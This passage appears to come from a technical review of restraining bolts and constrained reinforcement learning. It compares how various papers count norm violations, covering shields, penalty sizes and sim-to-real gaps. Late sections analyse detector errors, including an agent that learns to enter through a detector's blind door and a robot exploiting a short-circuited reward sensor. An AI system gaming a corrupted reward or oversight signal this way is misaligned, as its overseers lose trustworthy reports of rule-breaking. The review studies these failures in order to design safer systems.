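In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues instead let their merchant carry on after breaking a norm and reset only the automaton. They trained it for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms. Without any norms, its learning curve had been flat for some time by 3,000 episodes, which they took as evidence of convergence. Their figures show the merchant's route after training under each set of norms.

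Without the reset, a merchant that has had to cross one dangerous area has no reason to avoid the next, because it receives the penalty at every remaining step anyway. Neufeld and colleagues say this in a remark and do not show a run without the reset, but it follows from how the rewards add up. If the dangerous path were also shorter, taking it would even reduce the total penalty, because the run would end sooner.

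Where the automaton goes after a violation depends on the type of norm:

- **Immediate duties**, such as "do not cut trees", send it back to its initial state, where it can register the next violation.
- **Duties to achieve something by a deadline**, such as "after leaving home, reach the market before sunset", also send it back to its initial state. A merchant that misses sunset commits one violation, and the duty begins again only when it is next at home.
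- **Duties to maintain something until a deadline**, such as "after the alarm, stay out of the laboratory until the all-clear", send it back to the state it was in just before the violation.

The last type must be handled separately because the duty is still in force. If the automaton returned to its initial state, it would wait for a new alarm, and a robot that had entered once could stay inside without further penalty. If it returns to the previous state instead, every further step inside counts as another violation. The choice makes no difference for the original laboratory rule, because "not yet disinfected" is both the initial state and the only one from which the robot can break the rule.

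These conventions affect any count of violations. A merchant that arrives an hour late and one that never arrives each commit one violation. Exceptions also complicate the count. To let the merchant cut one tree, Neufeld and colleagues penalized it 100 points for cutting and rewarded it 100 points for cutting while it had no wood. The two cancel out, but the automaton for the ban on cutting still reaches its final state, so a simple tally would count this permitted cut as a violation.

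*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) goes further, using a bolt that permits violations whenever the values behind the norms justify them. A useful count of such an agent's violations would have to separate the justified ones from the rest.

### What the 2025 plots come close to showing

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues built the resets into the product process. The automaton now moves directly to the state it would have reset to, so the agent never receives a code for "rule broken" and learns of the violation only from the penalty. They trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 when its norms conflicted, and again showed its final routes.

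The paper also plots average rewards over 50 episodes, separately for the task and for each of two norms. These plots are the closest thing to a violation count in the three papers. Each violation of the norm against danger subtracts 2.9 points from the reward, so if the plot shows undiscounted penalties per episode, an average of −5.8 means two violations per episode. It is unclear from the caption whether the 50 episodes are a moving window during training or a test afterwards, and the paper gives no totals.

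When the map forces the merchant through a dangerous area, every episode includes at least one violation, so 5,000 episodes of training include at least 5,000 violations. These violations don't show how well the merchant learns, because no policy could have prevented them. The number of violations beyond this minimum would be informative, but neither paper reports it.

The only random event Neufeld and colleagues describe in the merchant's world is whether an attempt to escape bandits fails, and they set the probability of failure to 1. If nothing else is random, the greedy policy always takes the same route from the usual starting point, so a single final route shows all of its behavior from there. But it does not show whether training again with different random choices would have produced the same policy.

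Recording violations during training would have been easy. The 2025 method keeps a separate table of estimates for each norm and updates it with −1 at every violation, so a program could add up these signals. The code for all three sets of experiments is public, so anyone could rerun them and count the violations.

### Counting violations by finished policies

In the newest bolt experiments, violations were counted only after training. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under norms such as "vegan", which forbids eating ghosts. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which directly adjusts the probabilities of the agent's actions. For each method and set of norms, they trained 20 policies and tested each on 10,000 games.

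Without norms, the DQN agents ate about 3.7 of a possible 4 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, they ate about one ghost every 112 games (0.0089 per game), and the PPO agents ate one every 208. Over the 200,000 test games for each method, that is about 1,780 violations for DQN and 960 for PPO. The restraining bolt removed more than 99 per cent of violations, but the trained policies still broke a norm that an agent can follow perfectly by never touching a ghost.

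An average over 20 policies can also hide large differences between them. A rate of 0.0089 could mean that all 20 are equally good, or that 19 never eat a ghost and the other does so in about one game in six. In a version where the agents learned from screen images and had to eat a ghost early in the game, they failed in 14 per cent of games on average, but in only 7 per cent in the best trial.

The agents had more trouble with conflicting norms. When the duty to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points took priority over the vegan norm, the PPO agents neglected that duty in 3.6 per cent of games and the DQN agents in 40.6 per cent. Learning from images did not produce good policies for such conflicts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. These failures came after up to 20 million steps of training, so a designer can't assume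 that training will eventually produce a compliant policy.

Choosing the penalties added far more training. For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, and trained five policies with each combination. Each policy took 20 million steps, so the total was 10 billion, 500 times the training of the one policy a designer would eventually use. Many of the policies were trained with penalties too small to make the agent comply. Counting only the chosen policy's violations would therefore leave out most of the violations committed during the search.

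| Experiments | Training | Measured | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Giacomo and colleagues, 2019 | 3 minutes to 1 hour per task | Average reward; scores in runs without exploration | Violations, during or after training |
| Neufeld and colleagues, 2024 | 5,000 episodes | Final route for each set of norms | Violations during training |
| Neufeld and colleagues, 2025 | 5,000 or 10,000 episodes | Final routes; average reward per norm over 50 episodes | Total violations during training |
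| Neufeld and colleagues, 2026 | 2.5 to 20 million steps | Violations per game by finished policies | Violations during training |

### Learning in a simulator and acting in the world

De Giacomo and colleagues have a reasonable answer to violations during training. The agent commits them in a simulator, where they do no harm, and only the finished policy acts in the real world. This depends on an accurate simulator, virtual detectors that match the real ones, and an agent that stops learning and exploring once deployed.

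It also depends on the policy being good enough when training stops. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, Neufeld and Ciabattoni likewise say that their own guarantee holds "so long as an agent learns optimal behaviour".

De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the simulator can model everything about the world that the agent needs to learn its task. A small inaccuracy can make the best policy in simulation a bad one in reality. In the earlier example, one route to the disinfection station passes the laboratory door, and the other avoids it but is one step longer. With a penalty of 20, the short route is better as long as the chance of slipping through the door is below about 3.5 per cent. If that chance is 1 per cent in the simulator and 10 per cent in the building, the agent will correctly learn the short route and then break the rule in one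 real run out of ten.

If the simulator's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most d at every step, the chance that a fixed policy breaks the rule within H steps differs by at most H × d between simulation and reality. For runs of 100 steps and d = 0.001, this is 10 percentage points, so a policy that almost never breaks the rule in simulation could still break it in about 10 per cent of real runs. Limiting the difference to 1 percentage point requires d to be at most 0.0001, which is hard to verify for a physical robot.

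A trained policy no longer needs rewards, but it still needs the automaton's memory state, so the bolt's detectors have to keep working after training. In the simulator, they can read a guest's age from a variable. For a real party, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face recognition service could estimate it. If a detector error produces the wrong memory state, the policy will still take the actions it learned for that state.

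If the agent continues to learn in service, its violations are real, and the bolt has to keep imposing penalties. If someone leaves learning and exploration on but disconnects the penalties, each time the robot accidentally enters undisinfected, it earns the full 10 points. Its estimate for entering undisinfected starts at −10. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises above the 5.3 points for disinfecting first after 14 such entries, and the robot then starts breaking the rule deliberately.

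A change in the rules is a common reason to resume training. The 2025 method avoids some of this retraining, because the agent can ignore the table for a suspended norm and use it again later. In one example, the merchant is forbidden to cut trees at first but receives permission to cut one after 15 steps. It passes the first tree, cuts the second, and then leaves the others alone. But the agent can only use a table it has already learned, so a new norm still requires training.

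With Q-learning or Sarsa, the designer switches exploration off by setting ε to zero. If the designer forgets, the robot that spends three steps beside the laboratory door will still break the rule in about 14 per cent of runs. PPO has no such setting because its policy assigns probabilities to actions. The designer can make the agent always take the most likely action, but the deployed policy then differs from the one used in training and needs separate testing.

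None of the four sets of experiments tests these conditions on a physical robot. De Giacomo and colleagues describe an execution phase in the real world, but their results for the party robot come from an abstract simulator of a robotics competition. The merchant and Pac-Man exist only in software. These papers therefore contain no data on violations in real-world use, either by a robot that is still learning or by a trained policy.

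When no simulator is good enough, an agent can learn from records of past behaviour instead of its own trials, an approach called offline learning. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes offline learning as important in safety-critical settings because it avoids the need for safe exploration, but describes its combination with temporal-logic rules as insufficiently explored. One difficulty is that records from careful operators may contain no entries without disinfection. The automaton could still penalise such an entry, but the data would not show how easily a robot can go through the door by accident.

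## Experiments that count violations while agents learn

The restraining bolt papers include no counts of violations during training, but researchers studying other methods have counted them. They typically train two agents, one that can choose any action and one whose choices they restrict. In several of these experiments, the unrestricted agent receives a penalty for breaking the rule, as it would with a bolt, so its violation count gives some idea of what to expect with a bolt.

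A penalised agent may keep breaking a rule because it is exploring, because the penalty is too small, or because its value estimates are poor. The estimates can be poor because the agent has had too little practice or because a neural network approximates the values badly. Raising the penalty helps only if it was too small, so it matters which experiments can tell these causes apart.

### A reasonable reward with continuing violations

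In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a grid to a goal without falling into lava. Some tiles are slippery and tilt north or south, and an agent on one has a fixed 10 per cent chance of sliding in the direction of the tilt. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for falling into the lava. One group of agents learned from these rewards alone, using PPO. Two other groups also had a shield. The results are averages over five runs per group.

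Before training starts, the shield uses a model of the grid to calculate the risk of each action. This risk is the probability that the agent ever enters the lava if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold, which was 0.01 for one group and 0.001 for the other. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

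Both shielded groups earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward, but they fell into the lava throughout training.

A rough calculation shows that a penalty as large as the reward for the goal may not be enough to keep the agent out of the lava. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can avoid the lava by taking five extra steps. The detour lowers the value of the goal from 1 to about 0.95. If the short route ends in the lava with probability p, its value is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The short route is therefore better whenever p is below about 2.5 per cent, and an agent that falls in once every 50 runs could be following the best policy. PPO also keeps some randomness in its choices, so exploration must have caused some of the violations. Pranger and Könighofer varied neither the penalty nor the exploration, so their experiment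 can't show how much each contributed.

The shield's threshold also allows some violations, because it applies to each action separately. An agent that took 50 successive actions, each with a 1 per cent risk, would have about a 40 per cent chance of falling in.

In a second environment, the agent had to reach the goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It lost 1 point if caught and 0.01 points per step. This time the shield had a threshold of zero and was designed for an adversary that always made the moves worst for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoid capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary well, and the number of captures rose steadily throughout training. Its reward also stayed low, although the shielded agent's success shows that a much better policy was available. A small penalty can't fully explain these violations,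 because an agent that had learned the task and accepted capture as a worthwhile risk would have earned more than the unshielded agent, which had failed to learn it.

### Raising the penalty tenfold

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of penalty size directly. Its agents drive through LogiCity, a simulated street grid, from a fixed start to a fixed goal worth 1 point. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route. The agent must not drive into them and, on the larger of two maps, must also stay out of a military zone. On the smaller map, simulated inertia makes the agent repeat its previous move with probability 0.3, so it may fail to turn in time. Any violation ends the episode.

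Most of the agents chose among four "options", each of which drives to the next intersection in one direction. Before the main comparison, Ascari and colleagues trained agents with six different penalties, using five runs for each. The table gives the average discounted reward per episode at the end of training and the total number of violations in a run:

| Penalty per violation | Reward, large map | Violations, large map | Reward, small map | Violations, small map |
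|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the small map, a penalty ten times as large reduced violations by only about 12 per cent. One likely reason is that the agents already had a strong incentive to follow the rule. A violation ends the episode, so even with no penalty, an agent that drives into a pedestrian loses its chance of earning 1 point at the goal. Inertia may still make it worthwhile to pass a little too close to pedestrians, but most of the violations probably came from agents that had not yet learned the route or were exploring.

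These totals correspond to a fairly low average rate. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.7 means that the agent reaches the goal in about 36 steps. A run of 500,000 steps could contain about 14,000 such episodes, so 100 violations would be about one per 140 episodes. If every episode had lasted the maximum of 250 steps, there would have been 2,000 episodes, or one violation per 20. The true average lies between these two rates.

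On the large map, the penalised agents committed only about 140 violations per run, but none of them learned to reach the goal, whereas agents without any penalty did so consistently. The penalties probably discouraged the agents from exploring before they had found the goal, which lies at the end of a long detour.

The same problem affected a Lagrangian scheme, which adjusts the penalty during training. With a limit of zero violations and slow adjustment, the agents reached the goal but broke the rules 817 times per run. With the fastest adjustment, violations fell to 206, but the reward fell to zero. These figures are averages of three runs.

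Ascari and colleagues then compared these methods with their own, which estimates the probability that each option will finish without a violation. The method multiplies the policy's probability of choosing an option by this estimate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, if a policy is equally likely to choose two options whose estimated chances of finishing safely are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent will choose the safer one 90 per cent of the time. The agent chooses dangerous options less often, but it can still choose them.

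In the main comparison, each method had ten runs of 500,000 steps. On the small map, agents that learned the safety estimates during training had 79 per cent fewer violations than agents with a fixed penalty and 80 per cent fewer than agents with the Lagrangian scheme. On the large map, they had 83 per cent fewer than the Lagrangian agents. All of these groups learned the task except the fixed-penalty agents on the large map.

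When the safety estimates were learned before the main run, violations fell by 99 per cent on the small map and almost to zero on the large one. However, collecting the data for those estimates takes a separate phase of driving, and a count that starts with the main run omits any violations in that phase. The agents that learned the estimates during training are therefore the fairer comparison.

Even that comparison gives the restricted agents an advantage. Their safety mechanism has error-free sensors for the four neighbouring cells and correct rules about which moves are unsafe. The policies themselves receive only the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time, so a penalised agent has to learn the pedestrians' positions by driving into them.

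### A penalty of 1,000 points

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) tested a far larger penalty in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*. They compared their own method with two others on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. The Logical Options Framework subtracts 1,000 points from the reward for every step that breaks the rule, while the other method uses a reward machine that ends the episode at a violation. Each method had five training runs of five million steps, except that the Logical Options Framework had five million steps for each of its subgoals.

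After training, Manganaris and colleagues tested each policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. An episode counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and kept the rule throughout. The table compares a task without a rule to one in which the agent must reach a goal without ever entering a forbidden region:

| Task and machine | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Penalty of 1,000 | Run ends at violation |
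|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order, point mass | 84% | 99% | 0% |
| Two goals in order, quadcopter | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Two goals in order, walker | 99% | 91% | 1% |
| One goal and a forbidden region, point mass | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| One goal and a forbidden region, quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 3% |
| One goal and a forbidden region, walker | 85% | 9% | 4% |

The agents with the large penalty could reach two goals in order, so poor navigation does not explain their failure on the other task. The reward machine's agents failed on both tasks, so their results provide little information about the rule.

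Manganaris and colleagues conclude that neither large penalties nor ending the run reliably kept agents out of the forbidden region. But the success rates don't measure how often agents entered it, because an agent that stayed away from both the region and the goal would also fail. The penalised agents on LogiCity's large map show that penalties can keep an agent from learning its task.

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning separates the rule from the reward. For each action, the agent estimates the expected total reward and the lowest future safety level, where a negative level means a violation. It takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated safety level stays above zero. If no action meets that condition, it takes the one with the highest safety estimate. The agent learns both estimates from experience, so the designer does not have to supply a model of how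 the machine moves.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the lowest safety level with a discounted sum of all future violations, and the average success rate on tasks with a rule fell from 75 to 5 per cent. They argue that a neural network can more easily learn whether a violation will happen at all than predict a sum over a long future. A bolt's penalties form part of such a sum, so this result suggests that poor approximation could be a serious problem for a bolt that uses a neural network. However, the tested agent used the sum to exclude actions rather than subtracting penalties from its reward.

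Automaton Constrained Q-Learning does not protect the agent during training either. The agent ignores both estimates and acts at random on one decision in ten. Like ordinary Q-learning, the method is guaranteed to converge only if the agent keeps trying every action. Manganaris and colleagues measured success and reward but did not count violations during training. They also ran one policy on a physical robot arm in a storage cabinet, but had trained it in a simulator with identical geometry.

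### Choosing a success rate before training starts

A designer who can't accept an unknown number of failures may want to limit them from the first episode. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) presents a method that does this for tasks with deadlines. In the experiment, a simulated drone on an 8-by-8 grid has to collect a package, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with about 20 steps for each stage. It also earns rewards for flying over places worth monitoring. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.9.

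The drone does not know the exact probabilities, but it knows which moves are possible and which outcome of each action has at least a certain probability, here 0.9. This is enough to plan a shortest route to completing the task. Suppose that the drone is d moves from completion with k steps left. Each intended move brings it one step closer, and each unintended move sets it back by at most one step. It therefore finishes in time if it makes no more than (k − d)/2 unintended moves. If the chance of an unintended move is at most ε (here not the exploration rate), the probability of success is at least

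the sum of C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(k − i), for i from 0 to (k − d)/2, rounded down

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k steps. For example, a drone that is four moves away with six steps left can afford one unintended move, so its chance of success is at least 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 0.886. With only four steps left it can't afford any, and the bound falls to 0.656.

Before training, the algorithm checks the worst outcome of every action. If the designer asks for a success rate of 0.7, the algorithm allows actions that might leave the drone in the first of these situations, but not actions that might leave it in the second. When no allowed action remains, the drone follows the shortest route. Otherwise, it is free to explore and collect rewards.

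With a required rate of 0.7, the drone completed the task in 341,060 of 400,000 training episodes, or 85.3 per cent. For comparison, Aksaray and colleagues trained an unrestricted Q-learning agent that received a reward only for completing the task. It succeeded in 143,312 episodes, or 35.8 per cent, although it eventually learned to take a shortest path. Each figure is a single total, not an average over repeated runs.

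The unrestricted agent received no penalty for failing, but it also had no competing reward, and it stored its estimates in a table rather than a neural network. Its failures must therefore have come from incomplete learning, exploration and unintended moves. Learning was slow because the table had about 86,000 entries and the agent received no reward until it had completed all the stages. The restricted agent could plan a route from the start, so much of the difference between the two success rates comes from the information each agent had beforehand.

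The guarantee requires that the drone can always recover from a mistake. It does not cover the laboratory rule, because a robot that enters without being disinfected can never return to an accepting state.

### Switching between a compliant policy and a learning one

In *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024), the agent chooses at random between two policies at the start of each episode. One follows the shortest route to completing the task, and the other learns only to earn rewards. The method doesn't restrict individual actions, but it needs the same kind of prior knowledge as the 2021 method to plan the route.

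The agent follows the compliant policy in every episode until it has enough evidence of how well that policy works. It then calculates a cautious lower estimate of the policy's success rate using a Wilson confidence interval. The probability of choosing the compliant policy is the required success rate divided by this lower estimate, capped at 1.

Suppose the required success rate is 0.7 and the compliant policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. At the 99 per cent confidence level that Lin and colleagues used, the lower estimate of the policy's success rate is 0.861. The agent then follows the compliant policy with probability 0.7/0.861, or 81 per cent, and can spend the other 19 per cent of episodes learning. After 950 successes in 1,000 episodes, the lower estimate is 0.929 and the share of learning episodes rises to 25 per cent. Even if every learning episode fails, the overall success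 rate is at least 0.7 as long as the compliant policy's true rate is no lower than the estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested this on the same delivery task, with ten runs of 1,000 episodes, and compared it with the 2021 method. The switching agent's success rate stayed close to the required rate, while the 2021 method exceeded that rate in every case and earned less reward. They didn't include an agent trained only by rewards, so the experiment can't show how a penalty would have performed.

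They also improved the calculation a designer uses to check beforehand whether the compliant policy is good enough. The new calculation works backwards from the deadline, using the worst probabilities consistent with what the agent knows. In one example with 17 steps left, it guaranteed a success rate of at least 0.798, while a simple formula guaranteed only 0.359. It also doesn't require every mistake to be reversible, so a designer could apply it to the laboratory rule.

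The guarantee covers only the average over both policies. In a learning episode, the agent has no reason to follow the rule, so a laboratory robot might enter without being disinfected in almost all of those episodes. Such frequent violations may be acceptable if the result is a late delivery, but probably not if it is contamination. The learned policy also never takes the rule into account, so the agent must keep switching between the two policies after training for the guarantee to hold.

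### An early comparison without a penalty

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) reported failure rates during training for agents with and without a restriction. In the first experiment, a robot on a slippery 20-by-20 grid had to reach a target by crossing a bridge between unsafe cells. Each move had about an 85 per cent chance of going as intended. Over 500 training episodes, the unrestricted robot entered an unsafe cell in 36.5 per cent of episodes, and the restricted one never did.

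The restriction, called safe padding, requires the robot to start with a rough belief about how it moves and to see which cells within two steps are unsafe. The robot uses this information to estimate the risk of each action and avoids the riskiest ones. At first it chooses only the action with the lowest estimated risk, but it considers more actions as it becomes familiar with a cell.

In the second experiment, Pac-Man had to collect two tokens without being caught by ghosts. Over 20,000 episodes, the failure rate was 52.7 per cent without padding and 10.8 per cent with it. These results need some caution, because Hasanbeig and colleagues also write that the unrestricted agent took 80,000 episodes to win for the first time, which conflicts with the 47.3 per cent success rate they report for it over 20,000 episodes.

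The unrestricted agents in both experiments received a reward for progress on the task but no penalty for breaking the rule. Their only incentive to stay safe was that a violation ended the episode, and with it the chance of a later reward. Their high failure rates show how dangerous free exploration was in these two environments, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent with a suitable penalty would break the rule.

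### Why penalised agents keep breaking the rule

The clearest evidence on exploration is still the maze experiment in *Assured RL*, where random moves kept sending the standard agents into walls despite an infinite penalty. Brorholt and colleagues use a similar baseline, an unshielded Q-learning agent with penalties and a fixed exploration rate of 0.05. In a state where one of four actions breaks the rule, such an agent will choose that action at least 1.25 per cent of the time, however long it trains.

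The LogiCity tests are the most informative about penalty size. Raising the penalty made little difference in these tests, but the largest penalty only equaled the reward for the goal, and the prospect of losing that reward already deterred violations. The result therefore does not carry over to tasks where the agent can break the rule and still finish its work, as the laboratory robot can.

The contribution of neural networks is harder to isolate. When Manganaris and colleagues changed the safety estimate, their results suggested that approximation is a cause, but they measured the success of finished policies rather than violations during learning. Researchers could learn more by testing the policy at regular intervals during training with exploration switched off. Violations that disappeared in these tests would be due to exploration. If the others persisted under a much larger penalty,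 poor estimates would be the likely cause. None of the experiments in this section combined these two tests.

The available results therefore do not support a single figure for the violation rate that remains after long training with a penalty. Even the estimate for LogiCity's small map, 0.7 to 5 per cent of episodes, is an average that includes the early episodes, when the agents had learned least.

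### What restricting the agent costs

Restrictions prevent more violations than penalties do in these experiments, but they need information that a bolt does not. The shield for the lava grid requires a complete model of the dangers, including the probabilities of sliding. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates this model automatically for their own grid environments. For other tasks, the designer must build it, and the current software handles only small state spaces. The LogiCity method does not need a model of how the agent moves, but the designer must provide the safety rules, the sensors and the four options.

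A restriction also works only if the agent has a safe alternative to the blocked action. A car already too close to a pedestrian may have none, so a shield that checks only one step ahead may intervene too late. On LogiCity's small map, where inertia can delay a turn, agents with a one-step shield had about four times as many violations as agents that learned the safety of whole options during training.

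Too much caution can lower the reward. In the drone experiment, the true chance of an unintended move was 10 per cent, but Aksaray and colleagues also tested what happened when the designer assumed a higher one:

| Required success rate | Assumed chance of an unintended move | Episodes in which the task succeeded | Average reward in the last 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 54.1% | 205.8 |
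| 0.7 | 10% | 83.9% | 193.9 |
| 0.7 | 15% | 95.5% | 155.5 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 99.0% | 130.6 |

Doubling the assumed chance from 10 to 20 per cent cut the reward by a third. The task succeeded far more often than the designer required, but the drone had less freedom to collect rewards on the way. Hasanbeig and colleagues likewise warn that their risk limit can change the final policy when the safest route is not the best one.

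Restrictions do not always slow learning, however. In the bridge experiment, the restricted robot converged in 170 episodes, and the unrestricted one in 500. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested shields in Seaquest, a video game in which the player must not run out of oxygen. Agents with a shield learned faster and performed better than an unconstrained agent, even when the shield was not ideal. Keeping the oxygen supply up also helps the player score, so the rule steered the agents towards good play.

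Restrictions have another advantage when training takes place on a real machine. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) points out that a violation there can interrupt learning and require a person to intervene. If someone has to clean the laboratory after each undisinfected entry, a robot that makes 100 such entries will lose a lot of training time, even if its final policy is good.

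## How a detection error changes what is enforced

The agents on LogiCity had error-free sensors, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler assume a correct labelling function. A physical robot relies on cameras and door switches, which sometimes give wrong readings. The automaton's only input at each step is a label, the set of propositions that the detectors report as true. It accepts or rejects the sequence of labels, even if they don't match what happened.

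De Giacomo and colleagues assume correct detection in Theorem 6, whose product process requires that the automata's states "are progressed correctly by the environment". If the labels are wrong, the theorem may still hold, but for a different rule. If the detectors err at random, at rates that depend only on the robot's position and action, the product process is still an ordinary MDP. Q-learning still converges, but to the policy that earns the most reward under the reported labels. The bounds on finite training likewise apply only to the violations that the detectors report. Even 3,000 clean test runs do not measure real entries if the same faulty detector checked them.

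The theorem does not apply to some errors. If a camera stays dirty for a whole run, the dirt affects every later label, but neither the robot's position nor the memory state records it. The warning light that the robot could not see caused the same problem.

### A wrong memory state or a wrong reward

A bolt sends the agent a reward and a code for the memory state. A detection error can corrupt only the code or both the code and the reward.

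If a simulator calculates the penalties from the robot's true situation while an imperfect detector supplies the code, a detection error makes only the code wrong. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, assuming that the agent receives the true rewards during training and needs only the imperfect detector afterwards.

If the bolt calculates rewards from its own readings, a faulty reading also makes the reward wrong. The original bolt does this, but its detectors copy a simulator's variables and make no mistakes during training, so errors begin only when the finished policy is deployed. If an agent learns in the real world, sensor errors distort the rewards it learns from.

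The difference matters a great deal for what the agent learns. Suppose the dispenser at the disinfection station is sometimes empty, and the detector reports *dis* whenever the robot stands there. The robot arrives at the laboratory door with the code for "disinfected", which is wrong with probability e. It can enter at once or spend six extra steps on a second station that always works. (It also needs to remember having made the second trip, because the code stays the same.)

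With a correct penalty of 20, entering at once is worth 10 − 20e on average, and the second trip is worth 5.3. The best policy therefore enters at once only if e is below about 23 per cent. With a penalty of 100, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. Training teaches the agent how far to rely on the code. A larger penalty makes the agent more careful, but it still accepts some violations.

If the bolt calculates the penalty from the same mistaken reading, it does not penalize the entry. Entering at once is then worth 10 for every value of e and every size of penalty. Because the code and the reward are consistent, the agent cannot detect the mistake from its experience, and further training only makes it better at following the wrong rule.

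### Missed violations

Suppose the detector misses each undisinfected entry with probability m, independently of everything else, and never raises a false alarm. The expected penalty falls from r to (1 − m)r. Compliance remains optimal as long as this exceeds 4.7, so a penalty of 20 can withstand a miss rate of up to about 76 per cent. The earlier bound on violations becomes

V ≤ η / ((1 − m)r − r₀)

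where V counts real violations, whether or not the detector reports them. The last column of the table applies this to a penalty of 20 and an optimality gap of 0.3:

| Miss rate m | Expected penalty if r = 20 | Penalty r must exceed | Limit on violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 10 | 9.4 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 5 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 47 | None |

A designer who knows the miss rate can therefore compensate by raising the penalty. But if the detector also reports a violation with probability f when there is none, a real violation raises the expected penalty by only (1 − m − f)r. If both error rates equal p, the factor is 1 − 2p. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same factor for a system that learns from test scores, when a random error reverses every score in a group with probability p. On average, the learning signal shrinks but keeps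 its direction as long as p is below one half. According to the paper, this holds for that particular kind of error, not for faulty verifiers in general.

Known error rates also allow an exact correction. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that an estimate of how errors arise is enough to build an unbiased estimate of the reward. Let y be 1 if the detector reports a violation and 0 if it does not. The bolt can then apply a penalty of r(y − f)/(1 − m − f), which averages r for a real violation and 0 otherwise.

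Neither remedy works if the misses depend on where the robot is. Suppose the laboratory has ten doors, and the detector misses every entry through one of them but none through the others. At that door m is 1, so the expected penalty is zero whatever the value of r. A test that uses each door equally would still give an overall miss rate of 10 per cent, which makes a penalty of 20 seem ample.

If the blind door is three steps farther away than the nearest one, entering there is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.3, while disinfecting first is worth 5.3. The best policy under the reported rewards therefore walks to the blind door and breaks the rule on every run. The detector's miss rate rises from 10 per cent in the test to 100 per cent under this policy. The agent can find this door without knowing anything about detectors, because it tries all ten doors while exploring and its estimate stays high only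 for the blind one.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general account of such errors. It distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward, which in each state may be any function of the true one. In one example, a shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands under the water. The observed reward is wrong in the same way every time, so the error doesn't average out like the noise that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle.

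Without some assumption about the errors, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. The proof pairs any true reward function that has values between 0 and 1 with a second one that reverses it, so that a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Some pattern of errors makes the two produce identical observations, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. Its total true rewards over t steps in the two cases then sum to t, so a higher total in one case means a lower total in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

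Suppose the tenth door is a permitted entrance in one building, while in another it is forbidden but the detector fails there. The agent receives the same rewards in both buildings, so it cannot learn which one it is in, however long it trains. Everitt and colleagues obtain positive results only by assuming that the designer has secured some states against errors and that the number of faulty states among the rest is limited. For a bolt, this means testing the detector at each door, because its average accuracy over all doors can hide a failure at one of them.

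### False alarms

A false alarm can also remove the deterrent. Suppose the detector wrongly reports *lab* on 1 per cent of the steps that an undisinfected robot spends in the corridor. The probability of at least one false alarm in a 100-step episode is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The first false alarm moves the automaton to "rule broken", which it cannot leave.

If the bolt penalises the agent only on arrival in the "rule broken" state, then after a false detection a real entry into the laboratory goes unpenalised. The agent receives the code for "rule broken", and its best plan is to go straight into the laboratory for the 10 points. If the bolt penalises every step in that state, entering becomes even more attractive, because it ends the run and stops the penalties. Resetting the automaton after each reported violation keeps the deterrent working, but the agent occasionally receives an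 undeserved penalty.

The risk depends on how long the robot goes without being disinfected. If it reaches the station in six steps, the chance of a false report of *lab* on the way is only about 6 per cent, and later false reports are harmless.

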